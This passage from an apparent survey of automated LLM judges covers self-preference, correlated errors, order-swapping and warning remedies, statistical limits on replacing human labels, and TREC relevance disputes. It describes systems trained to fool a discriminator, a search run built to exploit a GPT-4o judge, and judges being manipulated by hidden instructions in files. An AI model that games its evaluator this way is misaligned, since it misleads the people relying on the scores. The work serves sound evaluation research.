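| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 put its own answers first almost every time, but the other judges also ranked them best. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same with much less justification. Sol came fourth when all eight judges' rankings were included, but would drop to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, if each model's ranking of its own answers were left out.

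The measure exaggerates the effect slightly. A judge that moves its own answer up one place pushes the other seven down by a seventh of a place on average. An impartial judge in this group would therefore seem to favour itself by about 0.15 places, because the others had demoted its answers. All eight figures are higher than that. A panel of physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have recognised real merits that the others missed.

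The preference extends to related models. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, no judge saw its own answers, but answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from other judges. The judge from the Yi family gave Yi's answers 50% support, while the other judges gave them 42%. Comparing the Yi judge's support for its own family with its support for others hid this preference, because Yi's answers were weak.

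Familiarity may explain part of the effect. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word of a text, and the judges assigned higher probabilities to the words in answers from their own family. Controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues also cite *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel et al., 2025), which found that judges favour models that behave similarly to themselves.

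*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having judges score selections instead of written answers. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection, which fits the idea that it comes partly from familiar writing. But judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as their own and lower when they were labelled as another's, even when the labels were false.

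In the medical study, by contrast, naming the models slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding names would have left nearly all the self-preference in that study, though it is still a sensible precaution.

### When the judge and the testee make the same mistakes

A judge can also favour a similar model for reasons other than style. If both have learned the same false statement, the judge will mark the testee's error as correct.

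*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers. Each model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. A weaker model gets 50 right, all of them among those 80. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they choose the same wrong option 14 times. The judge marks 64 of the weaker model's answers as correct. A perfect model would score only 80, because the judge would reject its answers to the 20 questions the judge got wrong. The real difference of 50 points between the two models shrinks to 16.

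Fourteen out of 20 is realistic and consistent with the audit of image questions described earlier. A stronger judge would make fewer of these mistakes, but an evaluator testing the strongest model available has no stronger judge to use. An independent answer key would expose the mistakes.

### When systems learn to exploit the judge

Researchers choose the planted flaws in these experiments in advance. A system trained against a judge, for instance with the judge's score as its reward, can search for flaws that nobody thought to test.

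In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021), Gao, Zhang and colleagues studied an earlier kind of automated discriminator. It was given a Reddit comment and two replies, and had to pick the reply a person had written. The researchers then trained a second program to write replies that the discriminator would classify as human. One early reply to the question "Why does anything exist?" was nonsense that began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother". The discriminator accepted such replies because its training data contained nothing like them.

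Gao and colleagues added these replies to the discriminator's training data and repeated the process many times. After about 30 rounds, the discriminator's accuracy stayed above 75% even when a new attack had just ended. Each round started with a fresh copy of the attacking program, and the discriminator kept training on the attacks from all earlier rounds. Its accuracy compared with that of the original version as follows, where guessing would give 50%:

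| Source of the machine replies | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful attacking program | 52% | 85% |
| GPT-3, most probable words | 70% | 86% |
| GPT-3, randomly sampled words | 46% | 63% |

The method worked even on GPT-3, whose replies the discriminator had never seen, though 63% is still low. A version trained only against the latest attacker forgot the earlier ones, and its accuracy on the most successful attacks was 41%.

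This experiment supports Hernández-Orallo's proposal that a judge should improve by competing with the systems it tests. But Gao and colleagues could correct the discriminator after every round because they always knew which reply was human. A judge of literary translations or business advice has no such known answer to learn from.

Language-model judges can also give high scores to answers with no useful content. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues paired long medical answers with unrelated questions, and some judges still scored the answers highly.

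The difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that newer judges resist many known flaws better, but it doesn't show how well they would resist a system that keeps looking for new flaws.

### Swapping the order and asking for reasons

The usual way to correct for the effect of answer order is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik tested this as one of nine judging procedures. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, it raised agreement with people by 0.5 to 5 percentage points, depending on the judge.

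On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points. Much of this drop comes from the scoring, which counts every tie as an error because every pair has a correct winner. If a judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, a single verdict will be right half the time on average, but the resulting tie never will. Swapping the order exposed verdicts that had depended on luck, without making the judges less able to recognise good answers. An evaluator could instead score a tie as half a point for each answer.

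The most successful procedure on MT-Bench combined swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 71.0%, with a kappa of 0.549. This was the best result for any judge and procedure, so it may be partly due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 58.0% to 69.5%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed.

The judges still preferred Markdown formatting even when their agreement improved. Under the combined procedure, Claude's preference for Markdown rose from 68 points to 73, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 76 to 74. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced them to 49 and 60 points. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would have chosen the combined procedure for Claude and missed the increase in its preference for Markdown.

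Zarei and colleagues let judges declare a tie and had them assess each criterion and reflect before deciding. Together, these changes reduced contradictions between verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65%. The experiment could not show whether the verdicts also became more accurate.

Swapping the order of two answers can't correct a judge's preference for long answers or for its own answers, because an answer's length and author are the same in either position.

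### Warning the judge

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies that require no training. They either warned the judge about a particular bias before it decided, or had it criticise its first verdict and then reconsider. They tested each remedy on all 21 combinations of three judges and seven biases.

The warning helped in 13 combinations, made no difference in one and did slight harm in seven. It worked best against invented citations:

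| Judge | No remedy | Warning | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 91% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 83% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 | 51% | 75% | 66% |

Self-criticism improved 20 of the 21 combinations, but it was less effective against invented citations. Without a remedy, Claude made 106 errors, of which the warning corrected 62 and self-criticism only 28. Claude's criticism typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still concluded that the verdict had been unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

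These results probably overstate how much a warning would help in practice. In the citation test, the answer with citations was always wrong, so a judge could do well by rejecting any answer that had them. A fair test would include right answers with genuine references. The researchers also told the judge which bias they had planted. When they asked Claude only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced it, its accuracy on the citation test rose by two points, compared with nearly six when they named the bias.

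### Panels of different judges

Evaluators can also average the verdicts of several models. This reduces the effect of any one model's preference for its own answers, and the evaluator can leave out a judge when scoring models from that judge's family. But Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel that represented the four families equally altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes.

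Averaging also reduces random errors, but only if the judges make different ones. For n equally accurate judges whose errors have a correlation of r with one another,

typical error of the panel ÷ typical error of one judge = √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured this correlation in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If judging errors were as closely correlated, the typical error of a three-judge panel would be only 8% smaller than a single judge's, and even an unlimited number of judges would reduce it by only 12%. With a correlation of 0.2, three judges would reduce it by 32%. Forecasting differs from judging, but these results are consistent with Philipp and colleagues' finding that their panels did no better than their best member.

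Using different kinds of model may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with cheaper models built to make decisions, and found that the two kinds tended to make the same errors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Combining the two kinds improved results only a little.

Judges can also share a bias that never shows up as disagreement between them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how people and language models rated the wordiness of answers. The models' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Adding similar judges would have made the average more stable but no closer to the human ratings.

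### Giving the judge evidence

Judges make some errors because they lack the information they need. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it would cost to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. In three attempts, a judge that saw only the reply flagged no errors. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

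The researchers, from the company Hosho, measured the effect on a larger set of claims. Giving the three judges the source text raised their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on good and bad answers, from 0.57–0.59 to 0.78–0.80. The judges differed in price by at least a factor of ten, but the worst one with the source did much better than the best one without it.

Giving the judge more material did not always help. The most relevant 11% of a source was almost as useful as the whole. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary alongside the article undid 82% of the improvement in precision, the share of errors flagged by the judge that were real. The judge may have counted harmless differences from the reference as mistakes, since an article can have many good summaries. A reference did help with questions that had a single answer.

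Feedback from an uninformed judge can also make a system's answers worse. In one experiment, a system's answers met 84% of the requirements in its instructions, but only 70% after the system revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the task. Simply telling the system to revise its answers raised the original 84% to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the unmet requirements raised it to 90%. Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions from their theory in advance, but only 32 of the 81 they tested passed, so their measurements are more convincing than their theory.

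### Judges that use tools

Evaluators can't always supply the evidence in advance. If an agent reports that it has corrected a spreadsheet, the judge may have to open the file to check. You et al. survey judges that gather such evidence themselves by running code, searching the web or inspecting files.

Judges with added tools or checking steps do not consistently do better on the standard tests than judges that only reason. On JudgeBench, TIR-Judge, which runs code, scored 66.7%, while the best of three reasoning-only judges scored 67.7%. The other four judges with tools or checking steps scored between 45% and 52%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges detect subtle errors in answers of different styles, TIR-Judge led 84% to 74%. The judges use different underlying models, so tools may not explain all the differences.

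JudgeBench and RM-Bench also give the judge a fixed pair of answers to read, so they only partly test its ability to find missing evidence. Tools are likely to be most useful when the result is outside the text, as with the spreadsheet. But they also create new ways to fail, since a judge may check the wrong claim, misread a search result, or be manipulated by hidden instructions in a web page or file.

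### How trained judges age

A judge that works well today may do worse on the answers of later models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this using difficult mathematics problems with known answers. The judge compared a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so it could not succeed by recognising the better model. They trained three open models as judges, each in three ways, using answers from older, weaker models. They then tested the nine resulting judges on answers from newer, stronger models.

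All nine were less accurate on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop could be because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. To isolate the effect of outdated training, Singh and colleagues trained new judges on answers from the stronger models. The new judges were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than the old ones on the newer answers. They also remained useful for older answers, where they were between 3.3 points less accurate and 2.1 points more accurate than the old judges.

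Judges' accuracy often fell more on new questions than on answers from new models. Judges were up to 10 points less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training than on new answers to familiar questions. Testing a judge on the questions it trained on will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new ones.

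## How many human labels are still needed: statistical limits on machine judging

An evaluator can correct for a machine judge's biases by having people score a small random sample of the answers, comparing their scores with the judge's, and adjusting the overall result. This is called debiasing. It can reduce the number of human labels needed, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that it can at best halve that number when the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges.

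### Judge bias as a formula

Suppose that every answer is either good or bad, and that the judge passes or fails it. Three numbers then describe the situation:

- **b** is the testee's true pass rate, the share of its answers that are good.
- **p** is the share of good answers that the judge passes.
- **q** is the share of bad answers that the judge fails.

The judge passes the good answers it recognises, which are bp of the total, and the bad answers it misses, which are (1 − q)(1 − b). Subtracting the true pass rate b gives the judge bias:

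judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first term counts bad answers that pass and the second counts good answers that fail. For a judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, two testees come out as follows:

| True pass rate | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Judge's score | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 8% | 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 54% | 16% | 70% | +10 points |

The judge's errors on the stronger model cancel out, so its score is correct. The weaker model gives more bad answers for the judge to miss, so its score is too high, and the real gap of 20 points shrinks to 10. Whenever p and q are the same for all the models tested, the judge multiplies every gap by p + q − 1, which is 0.5 here, and the ranking stays correct as long as this factor is positive.

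### Wrong rankings despite high agreement

The judge can rank testees in the wrong order when p and q differ between them, for example because it favours models like itself. The agreement rate doesn't reveal this, because a bad answer that passes and a good answer that fails lower it equally. If a judge agrees with the ground truth on a share r of the answers, it can overstate or understate a testee's pass rate by as much as 1 − r. It could overstate one testee's rate by that amount and understate another's, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only for testees whose true pass rates differ by more than 2(1 − r).

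At 85% agreement, the figure for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, this is 30 points. Here is a case where a gap of 25 points is too small:

| Testee | True pass rate | Judge's errors | Agreement | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Fails good answers, 15% of the total | 85% | 65% |
| B | 55% | Passes bad answers, 15% of the total | 85% | 70% |

Dorner and colleagues point out that leading models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing a correct ranking from agreement alone would require more than 99% agreement for every model. That is the worst case, and a judge with much lower agreement can still rank models well if its errors affect them all alike. The researchers simulated a judge that used the right answer for 60% of MMLU's questions and a random wrong answer for the rest. It preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

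Real judges don't make mistakes at random, and a judge can even reverse the ranking of models that are better than itself. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and each model it judges gets the same 80 right plus some of the other 20. Since there are only two possible answers, a model agrees with the judge on those 20 only by answering wrong, so the judge gives better models lower scores.

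| Testee's correct answers | Matches where the judge is right | Matches where the judge is wrong | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| 95 | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The example assumes that a better model correctly answers every question that a weaker one does. Earlier research on image classifiers found this to be mostly true. The reversal may be incomplete when questions have more than two options, because the judge and the model being tested can then give different wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues graded the ten best models on MMLU in July 2024 against the answers of Llama 3 70B, 79% of which were correct. The resulting ranking was badly wrong, though not fully reversed.

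High agreement can also make a false finding look statistically sound. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies in which a biased judge scored groups with no real difference between them. A standard test should report a difference in 5% of such studies. When the judge used a rating scale, false findings were most common where agreement statistics were between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a small bias is easier to detect when the judge makes little random error. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa did reduce the risk, but in one case about 37% of studies produced false findings despite a kappa of 0.81.

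### Prediction-powered inference

The standard way to combine many machine scores with a few human labels is prediction-powered inference. Chaganty, Mussman and Liang proposed an equivalent method in 2018 for older automatic measures, and it improved efficiency by only about 10% at the time. It works as follows:

1. The judge scores all the answers.
2. People label a random sample of them.
3. The evaluator subtracts the people's average on the sample from the judge's average on the same sample, which gives an estimate of the judge bias.
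4. The evaluator subtracts this bias from the judge's average on all the answers.

For example, suppose an automated judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 300, it passes 81% and people pass 78%. The judge seems to pass 3 percentage points too many, so the corrected estimate is 77%. This is lower than the 78% from people because the judge passed a slightly higher share of the sample than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average.

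The full correction can add as much noise as it removes. For the model with a true pass rate of 80% and the judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, a single human label has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The judge is wrong on 16% of the answers, equally often in each direction, so the difference between its score and the human label also has a variance of 0.16, and the evaluator gains nothing from the machine scores.

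A refinement called PPI++ applies only part of the adjustment:

estimate = people's average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

The full correction corresponds to λ = 1. The best weight for this judge is 0.5, which lowers the variance from 0.16 to 0.12 per label. With unlimited machine scores and the best weight, the number of labels effectively grows by a factor of

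gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. If m is the judge's own pass rate for the testee, then

ρ = (p + q − 1) × √(b(1 − b) / (m(1 − m)))

Here b and m are both 0.8, so ρ is 0.5 and the gain is 1 / (1 − 0.25), or 1.33. With the machine scores, 300 human labels give the same precision as 400 human labels alone, and the standard error falls from 2.3 percentage points to 2.0.

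The judge agrees with the ground truth on 84% of this model's answers. It agrees on only 78% of the answers from the model with a true pass rate of 60%, yet the gain there is slightly larger, at 1.40. High agreement can even come with no gain. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are good and a judge passes a random 95% of them without reading any. The judge will be right 90.5% of the time and have no bias on average, but its scores will contain no information.

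Dorner and colleagues, like Collot and colleagues, therefore suggest averaging p and q, which gives 0.5 for the judge that passes answers at random. They also proved that if people label a random sample and the method uses only pass-or-fail scores, no other unbiased method can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

### The factor-of-two limit

Their main theorem concerns judges that are no more accurate than the testee. If agreement is at least 50% and no higher than the testee's true pass rate b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the gain is at most 2, however many answers the judge scores. For yes-or-no questions, agreement equals the judge's own accuracy on the questions.

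To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them bad, and the judge makes 50 mistakes. In the best case for the evaluator, the judge fails all 50 bad answers and 50 good ones, so only half of the 100 answers it fails are bad. With unlimited machine scores, the evaluator can learn exactly how often the judge fails an answer, but still needs human labels to learn how often it is right to do so. The gain in this example is 1.9, and it approaches 2 as the model and the judge both approach perfection.

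The gain can be much smaller. If the model being tested correctly answers every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, and some others, the gain is at most 1.125. An evaluator who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels would still need at least 889.

A more accurate judge can save more human labels. If the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model being tested, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle reduce the labels to a quarter. To reduce them to a tenth, it would have to make no more than a fifth as many mistakes.

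The theorem matters most when the testee passes nearly everything. On a hard test where the best model gets 40% right, a judge with 80% agreement isn't subject to the limit of 2. The theorem also doesn't rule out large savings on tasks that are much easier to judge than to do, which Hernández-Orallo expects to be common. The limit applies equally to crowdworkers standing in for experts.

### How much judges saved in experiments

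Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain for real models and judges. On MMLU, they used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The gain was below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On TruthfulQA, the gain stayed below 2 even when the strongest model they tested judged the weakest.

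On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's choices with the majority choice of human experts for each of six models. The gain came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. A simple calculation suggests why. If two models are evenly matched and the judge is equally accurate whichever wins, then ρ = 2r − 1, where r is the agreement:

| Agreement | ρ² | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 1.19 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1.56 |
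| 85% | 0.49 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2.78 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 5.26 |

GPT-4's 85% agreement therefore corresponds to a gain of just under 2. This holds even when comparisons are evenly matched and the theorem's condition isn't met. At the 70% agreement typical of similar models, the judge adds the equivalent of only 19 labels to every 100.

Judges that express uncertainty do somewhat better. When Llama 3.1 405B gave the probability that an answer was right, instead of marking it right or wrong, the gain rose for every model tested. It reached slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. The researchers proved a similar limit for such graded scores, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

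All these models are from 2024 or earlier. Later judges are more accurate, but so are the models they judge, and the theorem depends only on their relative accuracy.

### Planning the number of human labels

In May 2026, Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turned the same mathematics into a formula for planning a study. The judge scores all N answers in a first stage, and people label a random n of them in a second. If the study would need n* human labels without a judge, then with one it needs

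n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

Suppose n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 machine scores, 65 human labels are enough. More machine scores help less and less, because n never falls below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. For the judge in the earlier example, with ρ² = 0.25, the minimum is 150.

This design is still subject to the limit, because a ρ² of 0.7 is possible only if the judge is more accurate than the testee. The formula also assumes that the evaluator knows ρ² in advance, usually from a pilot study. If the pilot suggested 0.7 but the true value was 0.5, the 65 labels would give the precision of about 126 labels instead of 200.

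Kim also considers labelling more answers of the kinds that the judge scores less reliably. Suppose that ρ² is 0.8 for one half of 1,000 answers and 0.3 for the other half. The design that needs the fewest labels uses 33 from the first half and 61 from the second, a total of 94. A single random sample needs about 101 for the same precision. The largest reduction in the cases examined was 12.9%. Dividing the labels poorly can increase the number needed by far more than that, and another equally precise design needed 195.

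Arawjo gives rules of thumb based on simulations. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, where the average gain was 1.57, but not if ρ² is below 0.2. The evaluator should collect at least 30 human labels for each system or condition, on randomly chosen answers. An evaluator who adjusts the judge's instructions should use separate data to do so. Otherwise the judge will fit the labelled answers better than other answers, and the correction will underestimate its errors.

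In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (August 2026) tested how much a weak judge adds when evaluating systems that retrieve documents and use them to answer questions. They started with 200 fully labelled answers and added up to 5,000 that only GPT-4o mini had judged. The average error in the estimated share of correct answers hardly changed, from 2.32 to 2.30 percentage points, and the uncertainty interval narrowed by 8%.

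The general formula predicts about this much. The tested system was right about 30% of the time. The judge passed 88% of the right answers but also 43% of the wrong ones, so ρ² was about 0.17, below Arawjo's lower threshold. At that level, 5,000 machine labels are worth about 40 human ones, and the interval should narrow by about 9%. The gain is small because the judge's scores contained little information. The theorem's limit was not the cause, since the judge agreed with the labels more often than the system was right.

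The judge may have been better than these figures suggest. An answer counted as right only if it matched a reference answer exactly, including capital letters and articles. Some of the "wrong" answers that the judge accepted may have been right but worded differently.

### Choosing which answers people label

Dorner and colleagues' theorem assumes that people label a random sample. An evaluator can instead use the judge's scores to choose the sample. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four collections in which people had already labelled every answer. The researchers could therefore reveal a few labels at a time and compare each estimate with the result from all the labels. Three collections contained human preferences between answers. In the fourth, AttributedQA, 19 systems had each answered 1,000 questions and cited a source, and people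 had judged whether the source supported the answer.

Their simplest method sorts the answers into ten bins by machine score, has people label the same share of each bin, and averages the human labels, weighting each bin by its size. It uses the machine scores only for sorting. Without the bins, the average squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference collections, and almost three times as high for one AttributedQA system. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the answers, the advantage of binning disappeared.

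Once the answers were in bins, even the best possible linear correction with the machine scores reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Bins and corrections mostly use the same information, so an evaluator can choose the simpler of the two and will probably gain little from using both.

Evaluators can get round the limit by labelling some bins more heavily than others. Consider again the judge that fails 10% of a model's answers, half of them wrongly, and misses no bad ones. An evaluator who knew this could have people label only the failed answers, and each label would be as informative as 19 labels on randomly chosen answers. But nobody can know that the judge missed nothing without labelling some of the answers it passed. If 1% of the passed answers were bad, an evaluator who had people label only failed answers would underestimate the failure rate by 0.9 percentage points,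 however many they labelled.

Liu and colleagues found both outcomes when they gave more labels to the bins where the machine scores suggested the most uncertainty. The squared error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, by half in the best case, but rose by 72% in the worst. There, the automatic scorer rated every answer in the top bin as almost certainly supported by the sources, so the method cut the bin's labels from 25 to 5, although people had found support for only 77% of those answers.

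A pilot study could in principle reveal such a bin. The researchers used about a fifth of the labels for a pilot and allocated the rest based on its results. For all 19 systems, this was less accurate than allocating labels by the machine scores alone. Averaging the two allocations was more accurate than using the machine scores alone for 17 systems, but the usual 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference collections, the averaged allocation helped in only one of eight cases.

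Labelling a different share of each bin made the scores more accurate for 13 of the 19 systems but did not improve the ranking. With 250 labels per system, this uneven allocation identified the best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% when people labelled the same share of every bin. A ranking depends on the differences between systems, so a large error for one strong system can change which system ranks first.

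### Assuming that the judge's error rates are known

An evaluator who knew p and q exactly could undo the judge's errors without any new labels. Rearranging the formula for the judge's score gives

true pass rate = (judge's score + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, a score of 70% becomes (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5, or 60%, which is the true rate in the first example.

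*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that an evaluator can reuse these error rates for other models, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on their answers. Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each model, whereas reuse would avoid the limit because one set of labels could serve many models. But a judge that favours models like itself breaks the assumption. If it passes 50% of a new model's bad answers instead of 40%, a model with a true pass rate of 80% will score 82%, and the old error rates will turn this into 84%, an error that more machine scores will not reduce.

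If the evaluator instead estimates the error rates from fresh labels for each testee, this correction has no advantage. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proved that the correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference when samples are large.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a compromise. The method uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. It then finds the pass rate and error rates that best fit all the human and machine scores, keeping the error rates within those ranges. The resulting estimate may be slightly biased, but it varies less from sample to sample.

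In their analysis, knowing the error rates exactly would give a gain of 1 + (N/n)ρ², where n is the number of human labels and N the number of additional machine scores. The gain would therefore keep growing as the judge scored more answers. With ρ² = 0.25, 300 human labels and 10,000 machine scores, it would be 9.3, compared with at most 1.33 without that knowledge. But if the assumed rates are slightly wrong, the resulting bias remains even when the random error has disappeared. The method is therefore most useful when human labels are scarce and random error is a bigger problem than bias.

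The theorem applies only to unbiased estimates, so it doesn't cover this method, but the measured improvement was still modest. The squared error was up to about 9% lower than with existing methods. A version that also sorted answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, equivalent to having 1.4 times as many labels. Both main experiments used a judge much larger than the model being tested, such as Llama 3.3 70B judging Alpaca 7B, so they don't show how well the method works on models as strong as the judge.

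### Biases that comparisons alone can't reveal

Some evaluators try to correct for a judge's known bias, such as a preference for longer answers, without any human labels. They have the judge compare many pairs of answers, then fit a statistical model that estimates both the quality of each answer and the effect of the bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2026) showed that the comparisons can't be used to separate quality from bias.

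Suppose the judge's choices put a long answer two points ahead of a short one. The long answer may be two points better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add two points for length. Both explanations predict the same result for every comparison, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help to tell them apart. In a test on 48 sets of real judgments, every possible size of the length bias fitted the data equally well, and multiplying the number of comparisons by 26 made no difference.

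The fitted model still produces a corrected score, but only because it assumes that quality is unrelated to length. The correction helps if this is roughly true and hurts if longer answers are better. It helped on LLMBar, where the worse answers are designed to look attractive, and hurt on SummEval and Nectar.

The correction was tested on 15 judges, each of which had to find the best 5 of 30 answers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the uncorrected ranking found 50% of the best answers and the corrected one found 82%. The correction made no difference for the strongest judges, which had little bias to remove. These tests favour the correction because they were designed to satisfy its assumption that an answer's length is independent of its quality.

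Xu and colleagues offer two ways to avoid relying on the assumption. An evaluator can obtain trusted labels for at least ten answers and use the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. In 6,000 simulated decisions, no correction that passed this check did harm. Alternatively, the evaluator can show the judge the same content at two lengths, so that quality is the same and any preference must come from the length.

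The second approach needs no human labels, but estimating a pass rate still requires them. The approach can measure only a bias toward or against a feature that the evaluator has thought of and can vary without changing the answer's quality. It can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the model being tested, so finding those takes trusted labels.

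## What happens where automated judges are in use

Organisations that regularly run evaluations have to decide how many human labels to keep paying for. Some still have people judge every published result, while others use an automated judge to decide which system changes to keep.

### Public rankings of models

GDPval-AA, a ranking of language models from Artificial Analysis, uses a Gemini model as the judge. Chatbot Arena, a widely followed ranking, relies instead on human visitors, who ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

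Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes, but its ranking has still been distorted. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes systematic problems with the ranking and suggests that some of them came from concessions to certain large model providers. If some companies competed on better terms than others, the ranking would mislead even with honest voters.

Comparing the GDPval-AA and Chatbot Arena rankings would not show how well a machine can replace human voters, because the tasks differ as well as the judges. GDPval-AA uses professional assignments, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena ask whatever they like. If a model came first in one ranking and fifth in the other, the difference could come from the tasks or the judges. A fair comparison needs people and a machine to score the same outputs, as researchers have done for search engines.

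### The dispute over search evaluation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organized the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems, since 1991. Research groups submit "runs", each containing one system's ranked results for a set of search topics. NIST pools the documents that the runs rank highest, and human assessors grade how relevant each one is. The grading usually takes six contractors two to four weeks, according to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024).

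*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could do the job of human assessors. The study used UMBRELA, an open tool that has GPT-4o grade each passage from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (perfectly relevant). UMBRELA reproduces a method from Microsoft's search engine Bing, which has used language models alongside expert human labellers since late 2022. The test covered 77 runs from 19 teams. For 27 topics, the human assessors graded the passages without help from a language model.

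The researchers scored each run by how well it placed relevant passages among its first 20 results, once with human grades and once with the machine's. Kendall's tau between the two resulting rankings of the runs was 0.89, which means they ordered only 5% to 6% of pairs differently. On a single topic, tau averaged only 0.55, so many of the differences cancelled out across topics.

The human assessors were stricter than UMBRELA. Of the passages it graded perfectly relevant, they gave 263 the same grade and 384 the next grade down. Some differences came from inference, as with a passage that described the Roman general Marius through a series of clues without naming him. UMBRELA graded it perfectly relevant to a question about Marius, but the assessor graded it irrelevant.

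The team also tried having assessors read only the passages that UMBRELA had not rejected, which cut their reading by about 40%. The resulting rankings were no closer to the fully manual ranking than the machine's was, although each approach covered different topics. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that machine grades could replace human grades for comparing runs.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, used the same data to argue the opposite. Very weak runs raise the overall correlation because they are easy to tell apart. Researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, but among the top 20 runs, tau was only 0.51 and about 24% of pairs were in the opposite order.

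Clarke's team had also entered a run designed to exploit the judge. The team collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade and compare them, and submitted them in the resulting order. The run ranked 5th under the automated judge and 28th under human judges.

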